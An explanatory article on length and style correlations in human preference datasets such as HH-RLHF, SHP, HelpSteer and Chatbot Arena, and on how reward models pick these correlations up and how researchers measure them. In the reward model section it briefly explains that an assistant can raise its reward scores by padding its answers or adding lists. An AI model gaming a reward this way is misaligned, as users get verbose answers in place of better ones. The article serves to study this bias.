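# Length and Style Correlations in Human Preference Labels

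## Human preference datasets and the reward models trained on them

Developers of chat assistants rely on people to read two responses to the same prompt and mark one as better. The prompt, the two responses and the mark make up a preference pair, in which the response marked better is called chosen and the other rejected. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score any response, and developers then tune the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Chosen responses can differ from rejected ones in ways that have little to do with quality. If they tend to be longer, contain more bulleted lists or use more confident wording, the dataset has a length or style correlation in its labels.

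HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of preference pairs, includes a question about fun bath toys for children. The rejected response is a paragraph of about eighty words that suggests a "bath horse", a large waterproof animal, and mentions playsets at the end. The chosen response is nearly twice as long. It opens with an exclamation, lists twenty items, one per line, including bath thermometers and comic books, and breaks off in the middle of the twentieth. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reproduces the pair in an appendix.

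Besides quality, a model might learn from this pair that many suggestions are better than one or two, which is a fair reading of what the parent wanted. But the pair is equally consistent with a preference for lists, length, exclamation marks, or responses that don't begin with "Well".

Other pairs combine these traits differently. In the same appendix, a user asks for the single most important skill of a receptionist, and both responses name organization and attention to detail. The chosen one calls this "really critical", while the rejected one starts by saying that it depends on the type of work. In another pair, a one-line joke about a "dumpster fire piano" beats a longer, more careful reply. The appendix groups its examples by how easily a small language model learned them, so they illustrate what HH-RLHF contains but don't show how common each pattern is. *Reinforcement Learning from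 Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a pair from another dataset, PRISM, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The preferred response, from GPT-4, was correct, but it was also longer and more hedged. It named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

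A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. As Liu and colleagues describe the procedure, developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To connect this number with the labels they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. Under this rule the probability that people prefer response a to response b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

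P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the following loss over all pairs with chosen response a and rejected response b:

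loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response one point lower. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence on its training.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change it. A raw score of 4 means little by itself, and there is no reason to expect two reward models to share a scale.

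The formula also explains how a reward model learns style. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the last layer alone is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' internal features. Such a regression puts weight on whatever differs consistently between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the only useful information in a dataset were that the response with a list won 60 of every 100 pairs. The loss would be lowest if a list added log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the reward. The model would then predict the 60% win rate exactly, but its training would not distinguish between annotators liking lists and better responses happening to contain them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a feature need not have caused the annotators' choices for a model to learn it.

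Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model in place of a human judge. The assistant writes responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the reward model gives higher scores for length or lists, the assistant can raise its scores by writing that way.

### Who judged, and what they judged

The datasets below differ in what their labels mean. Some labels record a direct comparison between two responses, while others are preferences computed later from ratings or votes.

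| Dataset | Judges | Task | Origin of the responses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Pick the more helpful response or, when provoking the model, the more harmful one | Anthropic's language models | About 169,000 pairs |
| SHP | Reddit voters | None; they voted as they normally would | Comments by Reddit users | 385,000 pairs |
| HelpSteer | Contract annotators | Rate each response on five attributes | An in-house Nvidia model | About 37,000 rated responses |
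| HelpSteer2 | Contract annotators | Give the same five ratings, then a preference | Mostly language models | About 10,000 pairs |
| HelpSteer3 | Contract annotators | Give a preference from −3 to 3 | Language models | About 40,000 pairs |
| WebGPT comparisons | Contract annotators | Compare two answers that cite web pages | OpenAI's web-browsing model | About 19,600 pairs |
| TL;DR summary comparisons | Contract annotators | Pick the better summary of a Reddit post | OpenAI's models and human writers | About 65,000 pairs |
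| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | Pick the better response to their own prompt, or declare a tie | Two anonymous chat models | Several releases, from 33,000 conversations up |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers | Score the responses in their own conversations | 21 language models | About 8,000 conversations |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | Pick the best of four responses | One model, prompted for variety | Almost 200,000 comparisons |

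HH-RLHF consists of two datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In both, crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn picked one of two candidate responses to continue the conversation. For the helpful part, they asked for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful response, so the public data labels the other response "chosen". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harmfulness. The public release is slightly larger, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026).

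Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Bai and colleagues mention that workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. At one stage, roughly twenty workers produced about 80% of the data. Workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

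For about 54,000 of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic generated several candidate responses, most often sixteen, and used an earlier reward model to select among them. Another 22,000 involve models already trained with reinforcement learning. Whatever the earlier reward models scored highly could have shaped these responses before any worker saw them, so the dataset isn't a clean record of human preferences from before reward models were in use.

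Chosen responses in the harmless part of the data are often bad. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 chosen conversations from this part and sorted them by hand. In 43.7%, the chosen response was itself harmful and was chosen only because the alternative was worse. In another 44.5%, the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. Only 11.8% contained a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Since the workers judged only harmfulness in this part, a useless response could beat a fluent one, and there is little reason to expect the same link between length and being chosen as in the helpful part.

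SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, takes its preference labels from Reddit votes rather than annotators. It pairs top-level comments under the same post, using posts that ask a question in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. According to Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset*, the page that documents SHP, a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other comment and still has a higher score. The order matters because an earlier comment has more time to collect votes, so its higher score may reflect only that head start.

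This method yields 385,000 labels for free, but votes are imperfect evidence of which comment is more helpful. Any given voter may not have compared the two comments, and nobody told voters to reward helpfulness. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an AI judge for SHP pairs whose instructions list "how interesting and entertaining" a response is among the reasons for an upvote. People also wrote both comments, so SHP can show what Reddit readers reward in each other's writing but reveals little about habits peculiar to language models.

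In the first of Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so anyone who wants preference pairs has to derive them from the ratings. The obvious rule is to label the response with the higher helpfulness rating as chosen and discard ties, but other rules are possible. The choice matters more here than elsewhere because verbosity describes how much detail a response contains, so a rule that added up the five ratings would make the label depend directly on length.

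Converting ratings into preferences also loses information. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that converted ratings worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley–Terry reward models. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them. For example, two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable. For HelpSteer2, they therefore had annotators rate both responses first and then state a preference at one of three strengths. Annotators could not choose a tie. The preferences followed the helpfulness ratings closely (a correlation of 0.90). But annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where the two ratings were equal, and a simple conversion would discard all of those pairs.

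Three to five annotators from the company Scale AI judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments. They removed the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement, as well as pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators on the remaining 7,118 pairs was far higher than in the raw data (a weighted kappa of 0.88 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). These pairs are easier to judge than a random sample, so a correlation measured on them may not hold for the close calls that were removed. Before that removal, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, either because stronger models had supplied more of the second responses or because people favor what they read last.

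The WebGPT comparisons and the TL;DR summary comparisons each cover one narrow task, so their labels are a weaker guide to open-ended chat. By contrast, visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, can submit any prompt and judge the responses by any standard.

Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, to start conversations that touched on values, but the responses were generated differently. PRISM sampled from 21 models with settings that encourage variety, whereas Community Alignment had one model write four responses with "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all, while those in Community Alignment differ more in topic and keep a fairly consistent style. A dataset can only reveal preferences about features that vary within its pairs. If both responses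 always contained a list, the labels could not show even a strong preference for or against lists. A weak style correlation can therefore mean either that the judges didn't care about style or that the responses they compared differed too little in style to show a preference.

### Collections that mix human and machine labels

Many reward models aren't trained on just one of these datasets. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it, and that the HelpSteer line is the largest recent human release. Human comparisons are expensive, and many new teams use feedback from AI models or an existing reward model instead.

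Popular training mixtures combine human and machine labels. The first Skywork collection, with about 80,000 pairs, includes human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer2, but most of it comes from sources such as Magpie and OffsetBias, in which language models wrote the responses and other models or a fixed recipe decided which one counted as better. The RLHFlow collection combines HH-RLHF, SHP and HelpSteer with machine-labeled sets such as UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4. The label "human preference data" is therefore inaccurate for both collections. If a reward model trained on such a mixture favors long responses, the cause may be the human labels, the machine labels, or both.

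Some developers construct preference pairs themselves. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. About 10,000 come from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, after the removal of pairs that annotators had judged about equal. For the remaining 36,000 or so, the developers had a stronger language model write deliberately bad responses and paired them with good responses from a weaker one. Normally the stronger model's responses would be preferred in most pairs, and a reward model could do well just by recognizing that model's style. In the constructed pairs, the rejected response has that style. Any correlation between style and being chosen in these pairs therefore reflects how they were constructed, not what people prefer.

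## Measuring how chosen responses differ from rejected ones

Researchers can measure a length or style correlation in several ways, and two of these measures can give opposite directions for the same data. The table below shows this with ten invented preference pairs. For each pair, it gives the length of both responses in words, the chosen length minus the rejected length, and which response contains a list.

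| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | +20 | Neither |
| 2 | 150 | 120 | +30 | Chosen only |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | +10 | Neither |
| 4 | 200 | 160 | +40 | Chosen only |
| 5 | 110 | 90 | +20 | Neither |
| 6 | 180 | 150 | +30 | Both |
| 7 | 140 | 130 | +10 | Neither |
| 8 | 100 | 120 | −20 | Chosen only |
| 9 | 130 | 170 | −40 | Neither |
| 10 | 150 | 650 | −500 | Rejected only |

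### Two measures of length

The simplest measure is the mean difference in length. If d₁ to dₙ are the differences in n pairs, then

mean difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

In the ten pairs, chosen responses average 137 words and rejected ones 177, a difference of −40 words, so the annotators seem to favor brevity.

The longer-wins rate ignores the size of each difference:

longer-wins rate = pairs in which the longer response is chosen / all pairs

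Here the chosen response is longer in 7 out of 10 pairs, or 70%, so the annotators seem to favor length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this share as the accuracy of always guessing that people prefer the longer response.

Both calculations are correct. They disagree because of pair 10, whose rejected response is 650 words long. Without that pair, the mean difference is +11 words and the longer-wins rate is 78%. One extreme response can outweigh nine ordinary pairs in the mean, but it counts only once in the longer-wins rate. Checking the median difference, which is +15 words, is a quick way to spot the problem. The longer-wins rate also matters for training, because a reward model could predict 70% of these labels by always picking the longer response.

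Ten pairs would prove nothing in practice. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time.

### Features that are present or absent

For lists, bold text or hedging phrases, a natural start is to compare the shares of chosen and rejected responses that contain the feature. Four of the ten chosen responses contain a list, compared with two of the ten rejected ones, a gap of 20 percentage points.

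But six of the pairs carry no information about lists, because both responses have one or neither does. The other four are discordant pairs, and the win rate on them is

w = chosen only / (chosen only + rejected only)

If four pairs each have a list in only one response, and that response is chosen in three of them, lists have a win rate of 75%. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) calculate such rates from two-by-two tables that count the pairs where only the chosen response, only the rejected response, both or neither had a feature. In their 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time.

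If q is the share of pairs that are discordant, the two measures are related as follows:

share among chosen − share among rejected = q × (2w − 1)

With q = 0.4 and w = 0.75, this gives the 20 points found above. The formula also shows how averages can hide a rare feature. Suppose that only one response has some feature in 2% of pairs, and that this response wins 80% of them. The feature's shares among chosen and rejected responses then differ by just 1.2 points, which is easy to dismiss despite the 80% win rate. Quoting the win rate alone is also misleading, because it can suggest that the feature affects many labels. Movva and colleagues guard against both mistakes by listing each feature's frequency beside its effect.

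### Correlations and log-odds

Some papers report a point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case where one of the two variables has only two values. To compute it, call the responses in each pair A and B. Let D be the feature's value in A minus its value in B, and let y be 1 if A was chosen and 0 if B was. Then

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the averages of D in pairs that A won and pairs that B won, s is the standard deviation of D, and p is the share of pairs that A won. If A were always the chosen response, y would never vary and r would have no value. Movva and colleagues therefore swap A and B at random. Counting every pair once in each order has the same purpose and simplifies the formula to

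r = mean of d / √(mean of d²)

For the word counts above, this is −40/160, or −0.25. If D instead records only which response is longer, as +1 or −1, the correlation is +0.40. The claim that "length correlates with preference" could refer to either figure.

With the +1 and −1 coding, r follows directly from the longer-wins rate w. The mean of d is w − (1 − w) and the denominator is 1, so r = 2w − 1. A logistic regression on the same variable, P(A chosen) = σ(βD), fits best when

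β = ln(w / (1 − w))

This is the log-odds of the longer response winning, the same quantity as the 0.41 for lists in the earlier reward model example.

| Win rate w | Correlation 2w − 1 | Log-odds ln(w/(1 − w)) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55.7% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.20 |

The 55.7% in the second row is the longer-wins rate that Singhal and colleagues report for the WebGPT comparisons. It is the same result as a correlation of 0.11, though someone who saw the two figures in different papers might think the win rate was the stronger finding.

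These conversions require balanced data, in which A and B are equally likely to be the chosen response, and +1 and −1 coding. If a researcher codes "A is longer" as 1 and "B is longer" as 0 and fits an intercept, the coefficient doubles, from 0.23 to 0.46 for the WebGPT figure. Keeping concordant pairs in the calculation with D = 0 shrinks the correlation to √q × (2w − 1). For lists in the ten pairs, this lowers it from 0.50 to 0.32. For the rare feature that appeared in the chosen response in 80% of its discordant pairs, the correlation would be only 0.08. The regression coefficient does not change, because a pair with D = 0 has no influence on β.

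No simple conversion exists once D is a difference in words. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) report three measures for the same judgments, which were made by language models rather than people. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, winners were 13 to 14 words longer on average, and the correlation was about 0.25, where 2w − 1 would be 0.48. When they forced all summaries close to a fixed length, the longer-wins rate fell to 57%, the mean difference to about one word and the correlation to 0.16. Length control therefore removed more than 90% of the association as measured by the mean difference, but about a third as measured by the correlation. The correlation fell less because its formula divides by the typical size of the length gaps, which had also become much smaller.

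### Holding length fixed

Lists and length often come together. In three of the four pairs above that are discordant for lists, the response with the list is also the longer one, so some of the 75% win rate may belong to length. To separate the two, Movva and colleagues put both into a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the difference in the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α accounts for any advantage of being response A. The coefficient β measures the association between the feature and being chosen among pairs with the same difference in length. Movva and colleagues rescale both variables to a standard deviation of 1, so an increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds of A being chosen by e^β. Standard deviations differ between datasets, so these coefficients are hard to compare across them.

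In the ten pairs, with each variable coded as +1, −1 or 0 and no intercept, the coefficient is 1.10 for lists alone and 0.85 for length alone. When the two are fitted together, the coefficients fall to 0.82 for lists and 0.73 for length, because each variable on its own had captured part of the other's association with preference.

Log-odds are hard to picture, so Movva and colleagues turn the result into an average marginal effect. For every pair, the fitted model predicts the chance that A is chosen if A has more of the feature, and again if B does, with the difference in length unchanged. The average gap between the two predictions is the length-controlled effect:

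effect = average of [ P(A chosen | feature in A, ℓ) − P(A chosen | feature in B, ℓ) ]

For lists in the ten pairs it is 35 percentage points. Without the control it would be 75% − 25%, or 50 points.

Such an effect compares a response that has the feature with one whose rival has it. In balanced data it therefore equals 2w − 1, where w is the win rate of responses with the feature on discordant pairs (those where only one response has it). An effect of +20 points means a win rate of about 60% on these pairs, not the 70% readers might assume.

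A regression of this form assumes that every extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount. The human judgments in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation with responses of up to 300 words, don't fit that assumption. The longer answer's win rate rose with the gap in length but fell once the gap passed 100 words, perhaps because very long answers in some languages contained gibberish. A single coefficient for length would average over the rise and the fall, and the coefficient for lists could then include some of the length effect it missed.

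Controlling for length can also remove too much. If people prefer lists partly because lists hold more suggestions, then comparing only lists and prose of equal length excludes part of the reason for that preference. The controlled figure is narrower than the raw one because it measures only the preference between responses of the same length, and it still doesn't account for other differences, such as accuracy.

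### Choices that change the figures

Some datasets let annotators declare ties, which researchers usually drop. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) study MultiPref, in which four people judged each of 10,461 comparisons, and drop the 26% of judgments that were ties. Among the rest, a response at least 1.5 times as long as the other won 73% of the time. If ties were equally common in those pairs, counting each tie as half a win would lower the figure to 67%. Both figures are valid, but win rates from a dataset that allows ties are not directly comparable with those from one that forbids them, such as HelpSteer2. PRISM participants scored up to four responses, and Movva and colleagues keep only the pair of best and worst responses, treating the other pairs as ties. Pairs so far apart in score may show stronger correlations than pairs with neighboring ranks would.

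Pairs of equal length raise a similar problem, since neither response is longer. An analyst can leave them out or count each as half a win for the longer response, and should say which. Nearly equal pairs are a bigger concern because there are more of them. Oprea and Bâra found that length differences in HH-RLHF cluster around zero, whether measured in words or characters. A difference of two words, which annotators would probably not notice, counts as much toward the longer-wins rate as a difference of two hundred. Many such pairs would pull the rate toward 50%.

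A minimum gap keeps small length differences from counting. Ferrara and colleagues, for example, call a response "long" only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In MultiPref, one response is longer in 99.5% of comparisons, but only 58.7% of judgments involve a "long" response under this rule. Raising the required ratio from 1.25 to 3 cuts that share from 73% to 21% but moves the log-odds only from 0.91 to 1.05, so the choice of threshold makes little difference to the estimate in this dataset.

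The unit of length can determine which response counts as longer. Singhal and colleagues count tokens, the pieces into which a language model splits text, while Movva and colleagues count words. The markers for bullets, bold text and headings add characters and tokens, but may not add words, depending on how a program splits the text. Two responses with the same word count can therefore have different token counts if only one is formatted, and controlling for word count would attribute that difference to formatting. Token counts also depend on the model and the words used. Ferrara and colleagues found that the Qwen models' tokenizer turned nearly every first name in their list typical of white Americans into one token, but most names typical of Black Americans into two or three.

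HH-RLHF stores each response together with all the dialogue before it, which is identical for the chosen and rejected responses. Counting that dialogue doesn't change the difference in length or the longer-wins rate, but it distorts any measure based on ratios. A 150-word response is 50% longer than a 100-word one, but with 400 words of shared dialogue added to each, it appears only 10% longer. The problem is worse for lists. If an earlier turn contains a list, a program that searches the whole text will find one on both sides, so a discordant pair, where only one response has a list, drops out of the analysis.

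### Prediction, reward and cause

Suppose again that responses with lists win 60% of discordant pairs. Writers often move from there to any of three claims as if they were the same:

- Lists predict the label: knowing which response has a list helps in guessing which one was chosen.
- Annotators reward lists: they count the list itself in a response's favor.
- Lists cause choices: turning the same content into a list would change which response some annotators choose.

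The raw label figure shows only that lists predict which response is chosen, since better responses may happen to contain more lists. A list can also change the choice without being what the annotator rewards. For example, it may help the annotator notice a useful suggestion they would have missed in a paragraph, and they then reward the suggestion. An annotator who likes lists may also still choose the paragraph because the list is wrong.

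To test whether a feature causes a preference, researchers have to change the feature and collect new judgments. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for length in *JudgmentBench*. Practicing lawyers first compared legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers' 66.9% preference for it could have been due to either quality or length. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker documents so that they were longer than the better ones by about as many words as they had been shorter. When twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments on the altered pairs, the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

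If the rewriting reversed the contribution of length and changed nothing else, length accounts for 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point lead over an even split, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 20.5. That assumption is doubtful. Yang and colleagues point out that the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, so even this experiment does not separate a preference for length from a preference for the added content.

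Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to change a feature of a response while keeping its substance. A language model rewrote the response to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less of it. People compared the two rewritten versions, so that side effects of rewriting would show up in both. Preferences between these counterfactual versions can differ greatly from the labels in the training data. Responses with jargon won 54.4% of discordant pairs in the training data, but people preferred the version with jargon in only 20.9% of the counterfactual pairs.

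Several things could explain that contrast. The training pairs come from the Skywork collection, where machines supplied many of the labels, and the prompts were different. The rewritten responses may also have been far more technical than ordinary ones. Still, the result fits the simple explanation that jargon usually accompanies expertise, and people dislike jargon without expertise. Similarly, when a model was told to make a response longer and change nothing else, people chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. This measures the effect of padding, which is only one way for a response to be long.

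Community Alignment includes some annotators' explanations of their choices. One annotator preferred a travel plan because its list format made the route easier to read and understand. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method had detected in each pair of responses. It found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four most prominent features, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from those not detected. This supports the claim that annotators reward some of these features, though people are often poor at reporting why they chose something.

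Even if all annotators reward lists, the labels can't show whether they are right to. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for a model in which each annotator adds a personal bonus to the true reward of any response with a given feature, such as a list. If the true reward of every response with a list rises by some amount and every annotator's bonus falls by the same amount, the predicted choices don't change. The labels can therefore show only that one annotator likes lists more than another does. However many labels there are, separating the preference all annotators share into real value and common bias requires information from outside the dataset, such as judgments from people already known to be unbiased.

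## Length differences in human-labeled datasets

People preferred longer responses somewhat more often than shorter ones in every human-labeled dataset in the table below. Chosen responses are on average about 5% longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 20% longer in Chatbot Arena. In those of these datasets where the longer-wins rate covers all pairs, people chose the longer response 56% to 62% of the time.

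The Stack Exchange dataset contains pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site, ranked by upvotes. RLCD is a synthetic dataset in which nobody judged the responses, and it serves only as a contrast.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, early helpful part | Crowdworkers | Longer-wins rate | 58.9% |
| HH-RLHF, both parts | Crowdworkers | Mean length, chosen and rejected | 79.6 and 75.7 tokens |
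| HH-RLHF, both parts | Crowdworkers | Mean difference | +2.87 words, +16 characters |
| WebGPT comparisons | Contract annotators | Longer-wins rate | 55.7% |
| TL;DR summary comparisons | Contract annotators | Mean length, chosen and rejected | 37.9 and 35.2 tokens |
| SHP | Reddit votes | Longer-wins rate | 62.3% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | Longer-wins rate | 59.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | Mean length, chosen and rejected | 191.6 and 159.8 words |
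| MultiPref | Human judges | Longer-wins rate where one response is at least 1.5 times as long | 73% |
| HelpSteer | Annotators' ratings | Correlation of helpfulness with length in characters, and with rated verbosity | 0.20 and 0.26 |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators' ratings | The same two correlations | 0.08 and 0.06 |
| RLCD | None | Longer-wins rate | 63.1% |

### HH-RLHF and its two halves

Oprea and Bâra report that chosen responses in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The difference of 16 characters is plausible, but the averages are too high for single responses. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a mean of 311 characters for HH-RLHF responses and 794 for the prompts, which include the earlier dialogue. An average of about 950 is much closer to the sum of these two means than to the mean for responses alone.

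Other details support this reading. The sample rows that Oprea and Bâra print contain whole conversations. They also find refusals in 72–73% of both chosen and rejected texts, which would be strange for final replies in a dataset of mostly requests for help. Their averages therefore very probably include the dialogue that both responses share.

The 16-character difference needs no correction, but it is less than 2% of 940 characters and about 5% of a typical response. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 79.6 tokens for chosen responses and 75.7 for rejected ones, which is also a difference of about 5%. A token in this dataset is about four characters long, so the 3.9-token gap is again about 16 characters.

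The medians are further apart, at 57 and 51 tokens. A minority of very long rejected responses may be pulling the two means together, as pair 10 did in the invented example.

Both analyses pool the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset. The longer-wins rate of 58.9% comes from a narrower set of about 46,000 pairs, which matches the number of helpfulness comparisons Anthropic collected before it began using reward models to select candidate responses. This makes the rate a better measure of what crowdworkers preferred when they asked for help. It also seems to show a stronger preference for length than the 5% difference in average length does, partly because the rate doesn't account for the size of each difference.

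The harmless part may be another reason. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores fell as responses got longer, and they point out that a short response, such as a refusal to answer, is often harmless. This result comes from a model's scores, not a count of labels, but it suggests that shorter responses may have won more often in this part. If so, the pooled figures understate the preference for length in the helpful part. Suppose the longer response won 59% of helpful pairs and 45% of harmless ones. Since harmless pairs make up about 27% of the data, the pooled rate would be about 55%, which is too low for the helpful part and too high for the harmless part. Reporting length results for the two parts of HH-RLHF separately would avoid this problem.

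### Web answers and summaries

The WebGPT comparisons have the lowest longer-wins rate in the table, at 55.7%. With 19,600 pairs, the margin of error is only about 0.7 percentage points, so the preference for longer answers is real but small. The answers averaged 169 tokens.

In the TL;DR comparisons, chosen summaries are 2.7 tokens longer than rejected ones. This gap is smaller in tokens than the one in HH-RLHF but larger as a percentage, at 8% of the length of a rejected summary compared with 5% of a rejected response. It is also larger relative to the spread of lengths, about 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.05, because summaries vary much less in length than HH-RLHF responses (a standard deviation of about 14 tokens compared with 74).

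The 2.7-token gap in TL;DR can be roughly converted to a longer-wins rate for comparison with WebGPT. If the two summaries in a pair had unrelated lengths and the length differences followed a bell curve, the longer summary would win about 56% of the time. Two summaries of the same post probably have somewhat similar lengths, which would make the rate higher.

Part of this preference follows from the task. According to Park and colleagues, annotators judged the summaries for quality and informativeness. A 35-token summary has to leave out most of a Reddit post, and three more tokens may be enough to add a fact. An annotator who followed the instructions perfectly would still tend to favor the longer summary.

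### Votes in place of annotators

SHP (62.3%) and Stack Exchange (59.6%), the two datasets that rely on votes, have the highest longer-wins rates among those that cover all pairs and reflect human choices. People wrote all the texts in both datasets, with very different amounts of effort. One Reddit user may write a single line where another writes three careful paragraphs, so length could be a better sign of quality here than in two samples from the same model.

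SHP's pair selection makes this figure harder to interpret, because the preferred comment in every pair is the later one. Long comments take more time to write, so they may tend to appear later. If they do, the preferred comment would often be the longer one even if voters ignored length. One could check this by counting how often the later comment is longer in pairs where the earlier comment scored higher. If that share were also about 62%, the SHP figure would not be evidence that voters prefer longer comments.

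Singhal and colleagues describe the Stack Exchange labels as based on upvote counts, with no rule about timing. Early answers have more time to collect upvotes, so if people post short answers sooner, timing should favor short answers there. Timing would then raise the rate at which longer answers win in SHP and lower it in Stack Exchange. Both rates are well above 50%, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole preference for longer answers.

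RLCD's rate of 63.1% is higher than either, although its pairs involve no votes or judges. An automatic procedure prompts a language model differently for the preferred and dispreferred responses, for example by adding an instruction to write unhelpful outputs for the dispreferred one. The strong length correlation therefore reflects the model's tendency to write longer responses when prompted to be helpful, rather than anyone's preference for longer responses.

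### Chatbot Arena

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports response lengths for 49,865 pairs from Chatbot Arena. The responses that visitors preferred averaged 191.6 words, and the ones they rejected averaged 159.8. The preferred responses were 20% longer on average, which is four times the relative gap in HH-RLHF.

Much of the length gap could come from which models wrote the responses. The conversations involve more than 70 models of very different quality. If the better models also tend to write more, visitors who cared only about quality would still choose longer responses on average. Separating a preference for length from a preference for quality would require comparing long and short responses from the same model, or at least adjusting for how often each model wins.

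MultiPref also shows a clear preference for length. Ferrara and colleagues found that annotators preferred the longer response in 73% of judgments with a large gap in length, which make up 58.7% of all judgments. If the remaining judgments split evenly, the rate for the whole dataset would be about 63.5%, slightly above SHP's. It would be higher if annotators also favored the longer response when the gap was small.

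Zhang and colleagues compare Arena with datasets in which GPT-4 did the judging, and conclude that GPT-4 typically has stronger preferences for length and formatting than people do. For length, their averages are mixed:

| Dataset | Judge | Preferred | Unpreferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 191.6 words | 159.8 words | +20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325.4 words | 239.4 words | +36% |
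| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198.3 words | 175.5 words | +13% |

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares each model's responses with a fixed set of responses from GPT-4. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) puts the average length of the GPT-4 responses at 364 words. Every time GPT-4 wins, one of these long responses counts as preferred. Since GPT-4 was stronger than most of the 258 models in the data, much of the 36% may reflect the length of that one model's responses.

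GPT-4 scored each response in UltraFeedback on four qualities, including truthfulness and instruction following, and the average score determined which response was preferred. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this procedure made format matter less. If they are right, the criteria a judge is given can affect the length gap as much as whether the judge is a person or a model.

### Verbosity ratings in HelpSteer

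The first two HelpSteer datasets contain more direct evidence, because annotators rated each response's verbosity as well as its helpfulness, both on a scale from 0 to 4. In the first dataset, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.26 with verbosity and 0.20 with length in characters. In HelpSteer2, these correlations fall to 0.06 and 0.08. Length alone accounts for about 4% of the variation in helpfulness ratings in the first dataset and less than 1% in the second.

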